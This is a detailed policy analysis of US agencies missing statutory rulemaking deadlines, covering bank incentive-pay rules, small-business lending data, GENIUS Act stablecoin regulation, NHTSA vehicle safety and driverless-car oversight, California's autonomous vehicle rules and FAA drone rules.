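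The six agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and a different one in 2016, but finalized neither. In May 2024 the FDIC and two other agencies proposed the 2016 text again, and the credit union regulator was expected to follow. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), Martin Gruenberg, then FDIC chairman, said the proposal would go no further unless all six agencies agreed.

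After the change of administration, the FDIC withdrew its support for the rule in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By September, the SEC had moved it from its short-term agenda to its long-term one (Advisors' Blog, *Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025).

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) recommended that each agency finish the rule as soon as practicable, and all six agreed. In December 2025 the SEC told GAO that it was closing the recommendation because it could not act alone. By March 2026, when the rule was almost fifteen years late, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator had nothing new to report. The housing agency was ready to resume work when the others were, and the Comptroller's office said its staff were still consulting the other agencies.

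GAO looked into the subject because three large banks failed in early 2023. Their top executives had received about $130 million in stock awards since January 2021, and one of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. It is unclear whether the missing rule would have prevented any of this. Incentive pay made up a median of 86% of executives' pay at the failed banks and 83% at similar banks that survived, and all the packages had some safeguards in line with existing federal guidelines. These similarities may mean that pay did not cause the failures, or that pay across the industry encouraged too much risk.

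Supervision has partly made up for the missing rule. Examiners reviewed executive pay at 15 of 21 large banks between 2017 and 2022 and raised concerns at eight of them. Unlike an industry code, supervision gives an outsider the power to object. But examiners work case by case and mostly out of public view, and they can change their standards without seeking public comment.

The mortgage and pay rules differ in more than the fallback, since one agency wrote the mortgage rules and six had to agree on pay. Even so, a hammer, meaning a default that takes effect if the deadline is missed, would probably have helped with the pay rule required by section 956. An agency that dislikes the draft can now keep the status quo by refusing to sign, and a strict default would remove that option, as the food-label hammer did. Lawsuits are unlikely to have the same effect, because no bank wants the rule and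 a depositor would struggle to show a concrete injury from its absence.

### Small-business lending data and a court timetable

Outsiders did sue over Section 1071, which requires lenders to collect and report data on credit applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or members of minorities. According to CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*, the purposes are to help enforce fair-lending laws and to identify what communities need. Congress ordered the CFPB to write the rules but set no date. In 2011 the agency told lenders that they need not collect any data until it had written the rules, so its delay meant that no data would be collected.

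In May 2019 the California Reinvestment Coalition, a community group, sued over the delay along with other plaintiffs. Without a statutory date, they would have had to rely on the *TRAC* factors for unreasonable delay. A settlement in February 2020 set dates for the first steps and a procedure for setting the later ones, which led to a court deadline of 31 March 2023 for the final rule. The bureau issued the rule on 30 March.

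Lenders' groups challenged the 2023 rule almost immediately, arguing mainly that the way Congress funded the bureau was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2024, but by then courts had paused the rule for many lenders and the bureau had postponed its compliance dates. Because of the litigation and postponements, the rule never came into effect (Steptoe, 2026).

The bureau, under new leadership, replaced the 2023 rule on 1 May 2026. The new rule covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 qualifying loans a year, up from 100. It also excludes farm loans, merchant cash advances and loans of $1,000 or less, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The bureau dropped many of the data fields it had added by choice. The replacement is poor evidence that the 2023 rule was premature, because the bureau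 had spent three years on that rule under a negotiated timetable and much of the reversal came from a change in policy.

FBT Gibbons' *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule, Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders* gives the new compliance date as 1 January 2028. If the bureau keeps to it, lenders will start collecting the data more than seventeen years after Congress asked for it and nearly nine years after the lawsuit meant to speed up the rule.

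## The stablecoin law of 2025

A payment stablecoin is a digital token that people use for payments and that its issuer must redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The tokens are recorded on a shared electronic ledger. The issuer holds reserves, such as cash and short-term government debt, to cover redemptions.

The *GENIUS Act*, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, bars companies from issuing stablecoins in the United States without approval from a federal or state regulator. Approved issuers must hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins and may not pay holders interest. Anyone who knowingly takes part in issuing stablecoins without approval faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to five years in prison, or both.

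The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) each write rules for the issuers they supervise. The OCC oversees national banks and, under the Act, federally approved nonbank issuers. The Treasury writes the rules on money laundering, sanctions and foreign issuers. A state may supervise nonbank issuers with up to $10 billion of tokens outstanding if its regime is "substantially similar" to the federal one, and the Treasury sets the principles for judging that similarity.

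All of these regulators, including the states, had one year to issue their rules. The Act also required them to use notice and comment, which made it hard to justify an interim final rule.

### The start date

The entire GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, 18 months after enactment, or 120 days after the federal regulators issue "any final regulations" to implement it, whichever is earlier. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it does not postpone duties that depend on unfinished rules.

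If the regulators had finished on the deadline, the Act would have taken effect on 15 November 2026, consistent with the law firm Morgan Lewis's estimate of November in *GENIUS Act Passes in US Congress* (2025). For about nine weeks after the deadline, each day of delay moved the effective date back by a day, so firms would still have had 120 days to prepare. After 20 September the effective date could move no further, so each day of delay shortened the firms' preparation time by a day.

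| If all the final rules come out on | The Act takes effect on | Time firms have to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2026 (the deadline) | 15 November 2026 | 120 days |
| 20 September 2026 | 18 January 2027 | 120 days |
| 21 October 2026 | 18 January 2027 | 89 days |
| 15 December 2026 | 18 January 2027 | 34 days |
| 1 March 2027 | 18 January 2027 | None; the duties start 42 days before the rules come out |

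The fixed date prevents anyone from delaying the Act by stalling the rules, but late rules burden firms, which do not control the timetable. David Zaslowsky, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, argues in *Tips For Issuers Left In Lurch Without Genius Act Final Rules* (2026) that firms may need to renegotiate banking and custody arrangements, hire auditors and install monitoring systems, which usually takes months. Small firms and new entrants would suffer most, since large issuers already have compliance departments.

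The phrase "any final regulations" was also ambiguous. Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out in *GENIUS Act Enacted* that the 120 days might run from the first regulator to finish or from the last. On the first reading, the Act could have taken effect for firms whose own regulator had written no rules. The delay made the question moot, because 120 days from the OCC's final rule of 21 October would end on 18 February 2027, a month after the fixed date.

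Congress wrote much of the regime into the Act itself, including a list of assets that count as reserves. But it left requirements for capital, the issuer's own money that absorbs losses, to the regulators. If its regulator is late, an issuer knows what reserves it must hold against its tokens but not how much additional capital it needs.

### The regulators' record

No federal regulator had issued its main GENIUS Act rules in final form by the deadline of 18 July 2026. Most had published proposals, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026) and Shrago's *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*, an article for the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. This record is worse than the one under Dodd-Frank, where agencies missed about two thirds of their deadlines.

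| Regulator | Proposals published by 18 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| OCC | Main rule (February); money laundering and sanctions (June) |
| FDIC | Two on standards and applications; one on money laundering and sanctions |
| NCUA | Licensing (February); operations and risk management (May) |
| Treasury | Principles for judging state regimes (April); money laundering and sanctions |
| Federal Reserve | None of its own |
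| All five together | Checks on customers' identity |

Some of these ten proposals came too late for the agencies to meet the deadline. Comments on the NCUA's second proposal closed on 17 July, one day before its final rule was due. The FDIC's money laundering proposal was open for comment until 4 August, and the joint proposal on customer identification until 21 August. The Treasury had not yet proposed its rules for foreign issuers. It also had not proposed an interpretation of the limits on non-financial companies, which under the Act should come from a committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

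The OCC issued its main rule on 21 October 2026, three months late. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the agency's notice, the rule covers everything the OCC had to write except money laundering and sanctions, which it will address separately alongside the Treasury. The rule and the Act both take effect on 18 January 2027.

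The Federal Reserve was the slowest of the four. It published its two proposals on 24 September (Federal Reserve, 2026), ten weeks after the final rules were due and four days after the last date on which final rules would have given firms the full 120 days. A 60-day comment period would have left it about eight weeks, over Christmas, to answer the comments and finish the rules. If the rules are not ready by 18 January, bank subsidiaries supervised by the Federal Reserve will be subject to the Act without capital standards from their regulator, while competitors under the OCC will have them.

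### Existing issuers and new applicants

Companies that already issue stablecoins can continue until 18 January 2027 under the state money transmission and virtual currency laws that have covered them for about a decade. Some of those laws are strict. According to Shrago, state capital requirements can exceed $300 million for the largest issuers.

For now, issuers still largely govern themselves on other matters, such as whether to freeze stolen tokens, and this has not worked well. Shrago reports that issuers failed to freeze stolen tokens during the hack of Drift, a crypto trading platform, and that one allegedly refused a law-enforcement order to help recover the money of scam victims in Wisconsin. The Treasury's proposal would require issuers to be able to block or freeze tokens even after the original buyer has sold them.

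From 18 January, an issuer needs approval. Congress had told the regulators to write their application rules and begin processing applications by the July 2026 deadline. But in August, the Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, said the OCC wanted to issue its final rule by November so that it could start processing applications in the new year, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026). The OCC would therefore start processing applications at nearly the same time as the ban on unapproved issuing takes effect.

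The Act gives applicants some protection against a slow regulator. Section 5, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, works as follows:

1. The regulator has 30 days from receiving an application to say whether it is substantially complete and, if not, what is missing.
2. It has 120 days from receiving a substantially complete application to decide.
3. It can refuse only if it finds that the applicant's activities would be unsafe or unsound, and it must explain why.
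4. If it makes no decision in time, the applicant has approval automatically.

If the regulator misses its deadline, a stablecoin application is approved by default, so the applicant does not need to sue. In *Barr*, by contrast, the FDA broke its 180-day limit for deciding generic drug applications and the court gave the applicant no relief. An overloaded regulator could approve an unsafe stablecoin issuer by default, although it can protect itself by finding the application incomplete.

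Even a firm that filed a complete application on the day the OCC finished its rule would get automatic approval on 18 February 2027 at the earliest, a month after the ban begins. Congress included a safe harbour for that gap, under which regulators may waive the Act's requirements for up to 12 months for firms with applications pending on the day the Act takes effect.

The safe harbour offers limited protection because it is optional and helps only firms that can file before 18 January, which may be difficult where the regulator has not finished its application rules. It is also carelessly drafted. For nonbanks, the waiver covers a "Federal qualified payment stablecoin issuer" with a pending application, but the Act defines that term as a firm the OCC has already approved. Regulators will presumably read it to mean applicants, since it would otherwise cover almost nobody.

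The waiver doesn't mention issuers that want state approval. Shrago says a state can approve issuers only after the federal committee has accepted its regime, and even the fast-track reviews are scheduled for after the Act takes effect. On that reading, a company with a New York licence could temporarily lack valid approval. The company could argue that the Act's definition of a state-approved issuer requires only approval by a state regulator and does not mention the committee.

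The Treasury can also grant limited safe harbours in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if it first justifies them to Congress. It is debatable whether the government's own lateness would qualify. Zaslowsky expects late rules to lead to exemption requests, enforcement discretion and informal transition periods, much as the CFTC and the SEC used exemptions in 2011 when the Dodd-Frank definitions were late.

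An unapproved company would have to stop issuing new stablecoins in the United States in January 2027, but crypto exchanges could keep selling its existing ones until 18 July 2028. This applies to a foreign issuer's stablecoins only if the issuer is able and willing to obey American orders to freeze or seize them.

### Bankers and state supervisors

Banking groups wanted the agencies to work in sequence, starting with the OCC's main rule. In August 2026, the Independent Community Bankers of America told the OCC to finish its reporting rules only after the core framework was complete, and asked all the regulators to coordinate better, according to ICBA's *Comptroller* (2026). The request makes sense for a small bank, which cannot comment usefully on a reporting form before it knows what it must report. But because the start date is fixed, working in sequence leaves less time for the later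 rules.

State supervisors objected to both the content and the order. They said the OCC's proposal had no objective capital requirement based on an issuer's size. The OCC expected most issuers to hold between $6 million and $25 million in capital, while the supervisors wanted a formula that would require the largest issuers to hold roughly 0.5% of assets. They also accused the OCC of misreading the Act by exempting national trust banks, which it licenses, from limits on what issuers may do. State supervisors have an interest in the outcome, since issuers can choose between state and federal approval and a lenient OCC would draw firms away from the states. Even so, the gap in capital is large enough to matter.

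They complained that the Treasury's principles would make states copy much of the OCC's framework before the OCC had settled it. New York proposed rules in June that largely mirrored the OCC's draft, and may have to revise them. Other states have probably been waiting for the Treasury's final principles, and they have little time. On one reading, the Act requires states to submit their regimes for review by 18 January 2028, which would make 2027 the last year for state legislatures to act. A bipartisan group of senators has asked the Treasury to confirm that states may apply later.

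Congress could settle that question or move the start date. In July Zaslowsky asked whether it might prefer to amend the date if the rules were not ready. The bill most likely to make either change is the Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill that would already amend parts of the GENIUS Act. It has been pending since a procedural defeat in the Senate on 15 September, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026).

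### Whether the OCC rushed

The OCC took 238 days to turn its proposal into a final rule, less than half the typical 500 to 600. Gould said the staff had started work before the President signed the Act. Even with that head start, the rule took fifteen months. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 AI bill, would allow 180 days.

The OCC asked the public 211 questions in its proposal and allowed about two months for answers, according to Davis Polk's *OCC proposes regulatory framework to implement GENIUS Act* (2026). Shrago, who criticises much of the proposal, thinks the questions reflected careful thought about the main choices, but so many might also mean that the agency had published a draft before making up its mind. The final document runs to more than 700 pages, according to Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules*, so the OCC does not seem to have saved time by shortening its explanation.

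The OCC did drop one disputed part of its proposal, which would have limited the rewards that crypto exchanges pay to customers who hold an issuer's tokens. Banks fear that such rewards will draw deposits away from them, and the American Bankers Association criticised the omission, as reported in EconoTimes' *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism* (2026). Leaving out a contested provision is an easy way to finish a rule sooner, and there was also a legal reason to do it. The Act forbids issuers to pay interest, but the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) finds no such restriction on exchanges.

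None of this shows that the rule was premature. Stronger evidence, such as a court striking it down or the OCC reopening it, usually takes months or years to appear. The capital requirement is most worth watching because an issuer's failure would test it quickly.

A lawsuit over the missed deadline was always unlikely. The Block's report on the deadline and Zaslowsky's article two weeks later mention none, though their readers would want to know about one. An issuer gains little from a court order when the Act takes effect in January anyway and the case might take longer than the rule. The firms with the best reason to sue are those under the Federal Reserve, if its rule is still unfinished when their competitors start receiving approvals. They could show a concrete loss of business and point to a date fixed by Congress. A challenge to the content of the OCC's rule is more plausible, since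 the banks and the state supervisors have already stated their objections.

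## Car safety and driverless vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars, often misses its deadlines by years, whereas the bank regulators missed their stablecoin deadline by months. In laws of 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 substantive rules. By April 2022 it had finished six, all between about five months and nearly six years late, and had not started three others. These figures come from GAO's *Implementing Leading Practices Could Improve Management of Mandated Rulemakings and Reports* (2022), and the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) still uses them.

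### Why NHTSA runs late

GAO looked closely at a handful of the rules and found three main causes of delay: changing priorities, technical difficulty and a shortage of staff. NHTSA was only a few months late in requiring seat belts on long-distance coaches, because it had started that rule in 2009, three years before Congress ordered it. A side-impact test for child seats was much harder because NHTSA had to develop both a crash test and a new dummy. It had spent more than ten years on that rule when GAO reported.

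A rule on electronic recall notices for car owners stalled because NHTSA's priorities shifted and its lawyers were busy with the huge recall of Takata airbag inflators. Between late 2017 and late 2020, under President Trump's first administration, 42 of the 47 rulemakings that the agency began were deregulatory. GAO also criticised NHTSA's management for setting schedules for reviewing drafts but not for the earlier research and drafting, which take much of the time.

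NHTSA usually answers that it starts a rule when it has enough data, as it told lawmakers in 2020 (Claims Journal (2020)). The law partly supports this. A federal safety standard must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", so that a carmaker can know in advance whether a vehicle will pass. NHTSA therefore needs a repeatable test before it can write a standard. The requirement protects carmakers from premature rules, but it also gives the agency a defensible reason to delay a rule indefinitely.

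The 2021 infrastructure law ordered 11 more rules. By December 2024 NHTSA had completed four of them, according to the agency's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024). One of the four was only an advance notice, on the strength of seatbacks. Another, finished more than a year and a half early, allowed headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. As with the coach seat belts, NHTSA had begun work on the headlight rule before Congress asked for it.

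NHTSA missed two-year deadlines for rules on automatic braking on heavy trucks, seat belts in limousines and automatic shutoff for cars with keyless ignition. The agency proposed a keyless-ignition rule in 2011, and in late 2024 it was still studying how long an engine can idle before carbon monoxide becomes a danger.

According to the same report, NHTSA had completed 34 of 46 mandates under the two older laws. That count is not comparable with the six of 22, because GAO left out minor changes and rules that involved no real policy choice. NHTSA issued 37 final rules in those three years, partly because the 2021 law gave it extra money. It has since shrunk from 790 employees at its peak in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

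Agencies can delay rules even after finishing them. In May 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking, including pedestrian detection, on new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving that date to 2031 and asked for new evidence on whether the standard is practicable and whether cars might brake for no reason (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency said that 2025 model-year cars struggle at high speed and in poor light.

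Tests of 2025 cars are weak evidence about 2029 cars, since NHTSA allowed more than five years so that carmakers could improve. The automatic braking rule may therefore not have been premature, even though the reopening makes it look that way. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially odd from a department that is speeding up driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

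### Drunk-driving prevention

The most contested deadline in the 2021 law was 15 November 2024. By then NHTSA had to require new cars to have technology that detects a drunk driver without the driver having to do anything, and then stops the car or limits its operation. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes that involved a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit.

Congress allowed the Transportation Secretary up to three more years, until November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the legal tests of practicability and objectivity. In the meantime, NHTSA must report to Congress at least once a year on the reasons for the delay and the expected timetable.

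NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 but has not proposed a rule. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the agency said it knew of no product on sale that detects alcohol both accurately and passively. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA warned that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions or tens of millions of mistakes. (An error rate of 0.1% on every trip would give about 227 million.) These mistakes would include stranding sober drivers and letting drunk people drive.

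The safety group Mothers Against Drunk Driving disagrees and says the technology already exists (MADD, 2026). The two sides may mean different things, because a prototype sensor can work in a test fleet without being reliable enough for every new car. NHTSA also says it needs production cars with alcohol sensors to finish developing its tests, but carmakers have little reason to install the sensors until a rule requires them.

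In January 2026 the House rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide if You're Too Impaired*. In late October there was still no proposed rule, according to Fix's *Kill-Switch Update* (2026). The annual reporting requirement has not achieved much either. NHTSA sent its latest report fourteen months after the previous one, and the section on the expected timetable contains no dates.

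### California's driverless-car rules

Congress has never set NHTSA a deadline for regulating driverless cars, but California set one for its own Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Federal law stops a state from setting its own safety standard for something that a NHTSA standard already covers. NHTSA has no standard for how well software drives, so states have been free to regulate it.

The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) required the DMV to adopt rules for self-driving cars by 1 January 2015. The rules had to cover proof of insurance for companies testing the cars with a driver at the wheel, and applications to use the cars on public roads beyond testing, with or without anybody inside. The statute itself set some requirements, including that manufacturers certify that their cars store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

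The DMV split the work in two and finished the easier half, the testing rules, on time. They took effect on 16 September 2014. The rules required a company to have a permit and $5 million of cover for damages, report any accident within ten days, and tell the state whenever the driver took control for safety reasons (The Register (2014)). On the first day the DMV issued permits to three companies for 29 vehicles, according to the Associated Press' *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California* (2014).

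The rules for public use took much longer. The DMV released a first draft in December 2015, almost a year after the deadline, then a revised draft in September 2016 and a formal proposal in March 2017 (California DMV). The final rules took effect on 2 April 2018, three years and three months late.

The first draft required every car to have a steering wheel and a licensed driver ready to take over. Google, which was developing a car with no wheel or pedals, objected strongly. The DMV held workshops in early 2016, and its next draft allowed cars with no driver as long as the manufacturer had tested them for at least a year (Government Technology's *California DMV Embraces Fully Driverless Cars in Proposed Rules*).

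The main reason for the delay was probably that nobody knew how to judge whether a driverless car was safe. The statute required the DMV to approve an application once it was satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads", but there was no federal standard to borrow. CEI's *Automated Vehicles Update* blames the legislature more than the DMV, because the statute required a special public hearing before the department could allow cars without a driver. But a hearing takes a day or so and cannot account for a three-year delay.

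In this case the delay seems to have improved the rule. If the DMV had met its deadline, it would probably have required a human driver, since the draft it published eleven months later still required one. It could have amended that rule later, but agencies tend to be slow to reopen finished rules.

The delay did hold companies back in one respect. The 2014 rules banned autonomous driving on public roads except as they permitted (Autoblog (2014)), and they permitted only tests with a driver. The ban mattered because the statute's own restrictions might not yet have applied. The statute left existing rights to operate driverless cars unchanged until 120 days after the DMV adopted its rules, and it did not specify whether adopting the testing rules alone would start the 120-day period.

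Companies could therefore test as much as they liked with a person at the wheel, and 50 had permits to do so by February 2018 (PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018)). They could not test a car without a driver or offer rides in one. Waymo, Google's sister company, began driverless tests in Arizona in late 2017 instead. The missing rules for public use probably did less harm, because the DMV did not issue its first permit for such use until December 2020, more than two and a half years after it could have done so.

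California's permit system also lets the state stop a company from operating driverless cars, a power it would not have under a voluntary code. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road.

Operators of heavy trucks waited much longer for rules than carmakers did. The 2018 rules excluded heavy trucks, and the state did not approve rules for them until 28 April 2026 (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*). That summer the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV, alleging that the department did not properly analyse the economic and human costs.

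### Federal oversight without a driverless-car law

A driverless car needs no federal approval before it goes on the road. As with any other car, the manufacturer certifies that it meets existing safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA can force a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The agency's other oversight arrangements differ mostly in whether a company faces consequences for ignoring them.

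| Arrangement | What firms must do | What NHTSA can do if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Safety self-assessments (2017) | Nothing; publishing one is voluntary | Nothing |
| Crash-reporting order (2021) | Report crashes of specified kinds | Seek civil penalties |
| Exemptions from existing standards | Keep to the exemption's conditions | End the exemption |
| Letter about emergency services (July 2026) | Nothing binding; NHTSA asked for proposed fixes | Nothing for ignoring the letter, but it can act on a safety defect |
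| Standards consortium (July 2026) | Nothing | Nothing |

The self-assessments come from 2017 guidance in which NHTSA listed a dozen safety topics and invited each company to publish an account of how it handles them. NHTSA does not approve the documents, and a company can leave out anything.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a more formal programme that would also have been voluntary. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that companies had suggested few would join, and that safety groups thought a voluntary programme too weak.

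The crash-reporting order has worked better. In June 2021 NHTSA used its existing power to demand information to order named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It did not need notice and comment, so it could act quickly, but it can also weaken the order quickly. In 2025 it reduced the reporting burden.

The duty is enforceable. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving important details of the pedestrian crash out of its reports. The reports also lead to further action, such as the investigation NHTSA opened in May 2026 into Avride, whose cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or failing to respond to other vehicles and obstacles. But the order applies only after a crash, and it sets no standard for how well a car must drive.

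Exemptions are the closest NHTSA comes to licensing driverless cars, and the aviation regulator used them in a similar way for early commercial drones. To sell cars that do not meet an existing standard (for example, because they have no brake pedal), or to charge for rides in them, a company can ask for permission to deploy up to 2,500 a year. It must generally show that the cars are at least as safe as ones that comply.

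Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026 for two years, under what the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* calls enhanced oversight.

The weakness of this oversight is that it depends on the car's hardware. A company that fits the same software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no exemption and so has no conditions to meet. NHTSA is also rewriting the old standards so that they no longer assume a human driver, which will reduce the need for exemptions. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. It said that whether the brakes come on at the right moment was a separate question, and no federal standard covers it.

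On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The letter set no standard and named no company (Fischer 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*), but NHTSA warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to act. Later that month Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced a bill that would turn the letter's request into law and give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards.

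On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced $5 million over three years for a consortium with an arm of SAE, the engineering body whose definitions of automation levels the industry uses. The consortium will develop performance standards meant to inform a single national standard. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the consortium should not replace binding rules made through the normal process.

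The group has a point that industry standards could be useful, because NHTSA's main difficulty is the lack of an objective test for good driving, and the companies' engineers know more about testing than anyone else. But NHTSA cannot penalise a company for departing from the standards until it adopts them in a rule, and it has set no deadline for adopting them.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) would be the first U.S. federal statute on the safety of driverless cars. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. Two earlier versions, in 2017 and 2021, failed.

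The bill would require every automated driving system to have a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can operate, and how the car deals with pedestrians, emergency vehicles and cyberattacks. NHTSA would have to issue a safety standard with this requirement by 30 September 2027. If it missed the deadline, it would have to send Congress a report explaining why. The same penalty has done little to advance the drunk-driving rule.

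Missing the deadline would matter less than usual, because the bill's main duty would apply even if NHTSA had not written its standard. A manufacturer could not sell a driverless car without a safety case. But without the standard, it would be unsettled how much evidence a safety case needs, and the bill does not require NHTSA to approve a safety case before the cars go on sale.

The text also has a drafting error. It requires an explanation of how the car meets each of the abilities "listed in paragraph (5)", but paragraph (4) lists them and paragraph (5) is about a report to Congress. A court would probably disregard the error, but a self-executing duty should cite the right paragraph.

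Preemption would start immediately too. Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state could prohibit the sale of its cars. States would lose that power before NHTSA had defined a good safety case, and perhaps before anyone outside the company had read it. They would keep their traffic, registration and insurance laws. The law firm Sidley thinks they might also be able to revoke an existing operating licence, so part of California's system could survive (*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*).

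The bill would replace the 2021 crash-reporting order with a national database, but the order would stay in force until firms had to comply with the database rule, so there would be no gap in federal reporting. States, however, would immediately have to stop requiring their own reports of the same crashes.

Sidley also doubts that the safety-case standard fits existing law. Federal safety standards must be objective, but the bill says a car must respond "appropriately" and give "sufficient" warning, and reasonable engineers can disagree about what those words require. NHTSA might therefore struggle to finish the rule on time for the same reason it has struggled with drunk-driving technology. If NHTSA did finish the rule, a manufacturer whose safety case it rejected would have a good argument in court.

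Carmakers and driverless-car companies mainly want relief from old standards and from differing state laws. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told a House hearing in 2025 that American firms were competing with China "with one hand tied behind our back". At the same hearing John Bozzella, head of the main carmakers' association, said NHTSA's "rulemakings take too long if they come at all" (BusinessWorld's *Automakers want US to move faster on self-driving car rules*).

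The complaint about slowness is fair, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which wants stricter rules, made a similar one that day. The claim that companies cannot expand without a federal law is weaker, because the leading operators were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week by July 2026.

Safety groups want binding federal standards that set a minimum level of performance. The bill would impose a binding duty on manufacturers, but each would choose its own measure of acceptable safety and then argue that it had met that measure. NHTSA has no performance test ready to put in the kind of rule the groups want, so a strict standard written by September 2027 might be premature. Waiting for a better one would leave the current arrangements in place for years.

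The SELF DRIVE Act has not advanced far. In May 2026 a House committee approved a large transport bill that requires safety cases for driverless trucks but leaves out the Act's provisions for cars. The Eno Center for Transportation judged that summer that a law on driverless cars was unlikely in the current Congress. If the Act does not pass by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it with new dates. Its first deadline, 30 September 2026 for the crash-database rule, has already passed.

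## Commercial drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has long held that nobody may fly a drone for business without its permission. A late drone rule therefore keeps firms from flying, unlike a late car-safety rule, which leaves driverless-car firms free to carry on.

### The 2012 deadlines

In February 2012 the U.S. Congress gave the FAA 17 drone-related duties with dates attached. These were the main ones, with the dates from GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015):

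| Due | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2012 | Decide whether some drones could fly safely before the rules were ready | First approvals in September 2014 |
| 14 February 2013 | Send Congress a plan for integrating drones into the airspace | November 2013 |
| 14 August 2014 | Final rule on small drones (under 55 pounds) | June 2016 |
| 14 August 2014 | Proposed rule to carry out the wider plan | Nothing by December 2014 |
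| 30 September 2015 | Safe integration of civil drones | Unfinished |

Two of these dates were less binding than they look. Congress set the small-drone deadline at 18 months after the FAA delivered its plan. The plan was nine months late, so on a literal reading the deadline slipped to May 2015, although auditors used August 2014. The Act required only that the plan provide for integration by 30 September 2015, the best-known date. Integration is also not the kind of discrete action a court can compel under *Norton*, so a suit to enforce that date would probably have failed.

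GAO warned in September 2012, seven months after the Act passed, that the FAA had missed one deadline and could miss others. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers to Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (June 2014) reported that the FAA had completed nine of the 17 duties, most of them late, and would miss both the August 2014 and September 2015 deadlines.

The main technical obstacle was that a drone has no pilot on board to see other aircraft, and no mature technology could detect and avoid them automatically. Operators could also lose the radio link, as the Navy did in 2010 with a drone helicopter that flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. An expert committee had worked for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards.

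These problems explain the missed 2015 deadline better than the missed 2014 one. The small-drone rule, due in 2014, covered only low flights within sight of a person on the ground, who could watch for other aircraft. The FAA had planned to propose that rule in June 2011, before Congress set any date, and three years later it still had not. Officials mostly blamed unresolved privacy concerns for the latest delay.

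### Permission by exemption

Congress had included a stopgap in the same Act. Section 333 told the Transportation Secretary to decide within 180 days whether some drones could fly safely before the rules existed, and to set conditions for any that could. The FAA used this power to approve operators one at a time. Applicants described their aircraft and the work they wanted to do, and successful ones received letters exempting them from the usual requirements, such as the certificate that shows an aircraft is safe to fly.

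The FAA was also late with the stopgap, granting the first exemptions to six film and television companies on 25 September 2014, two years after the 180-day deadline. By 10 December it had received 167 requests and still had about 156 to decide, according to the law firm Carlton Fields (2014).

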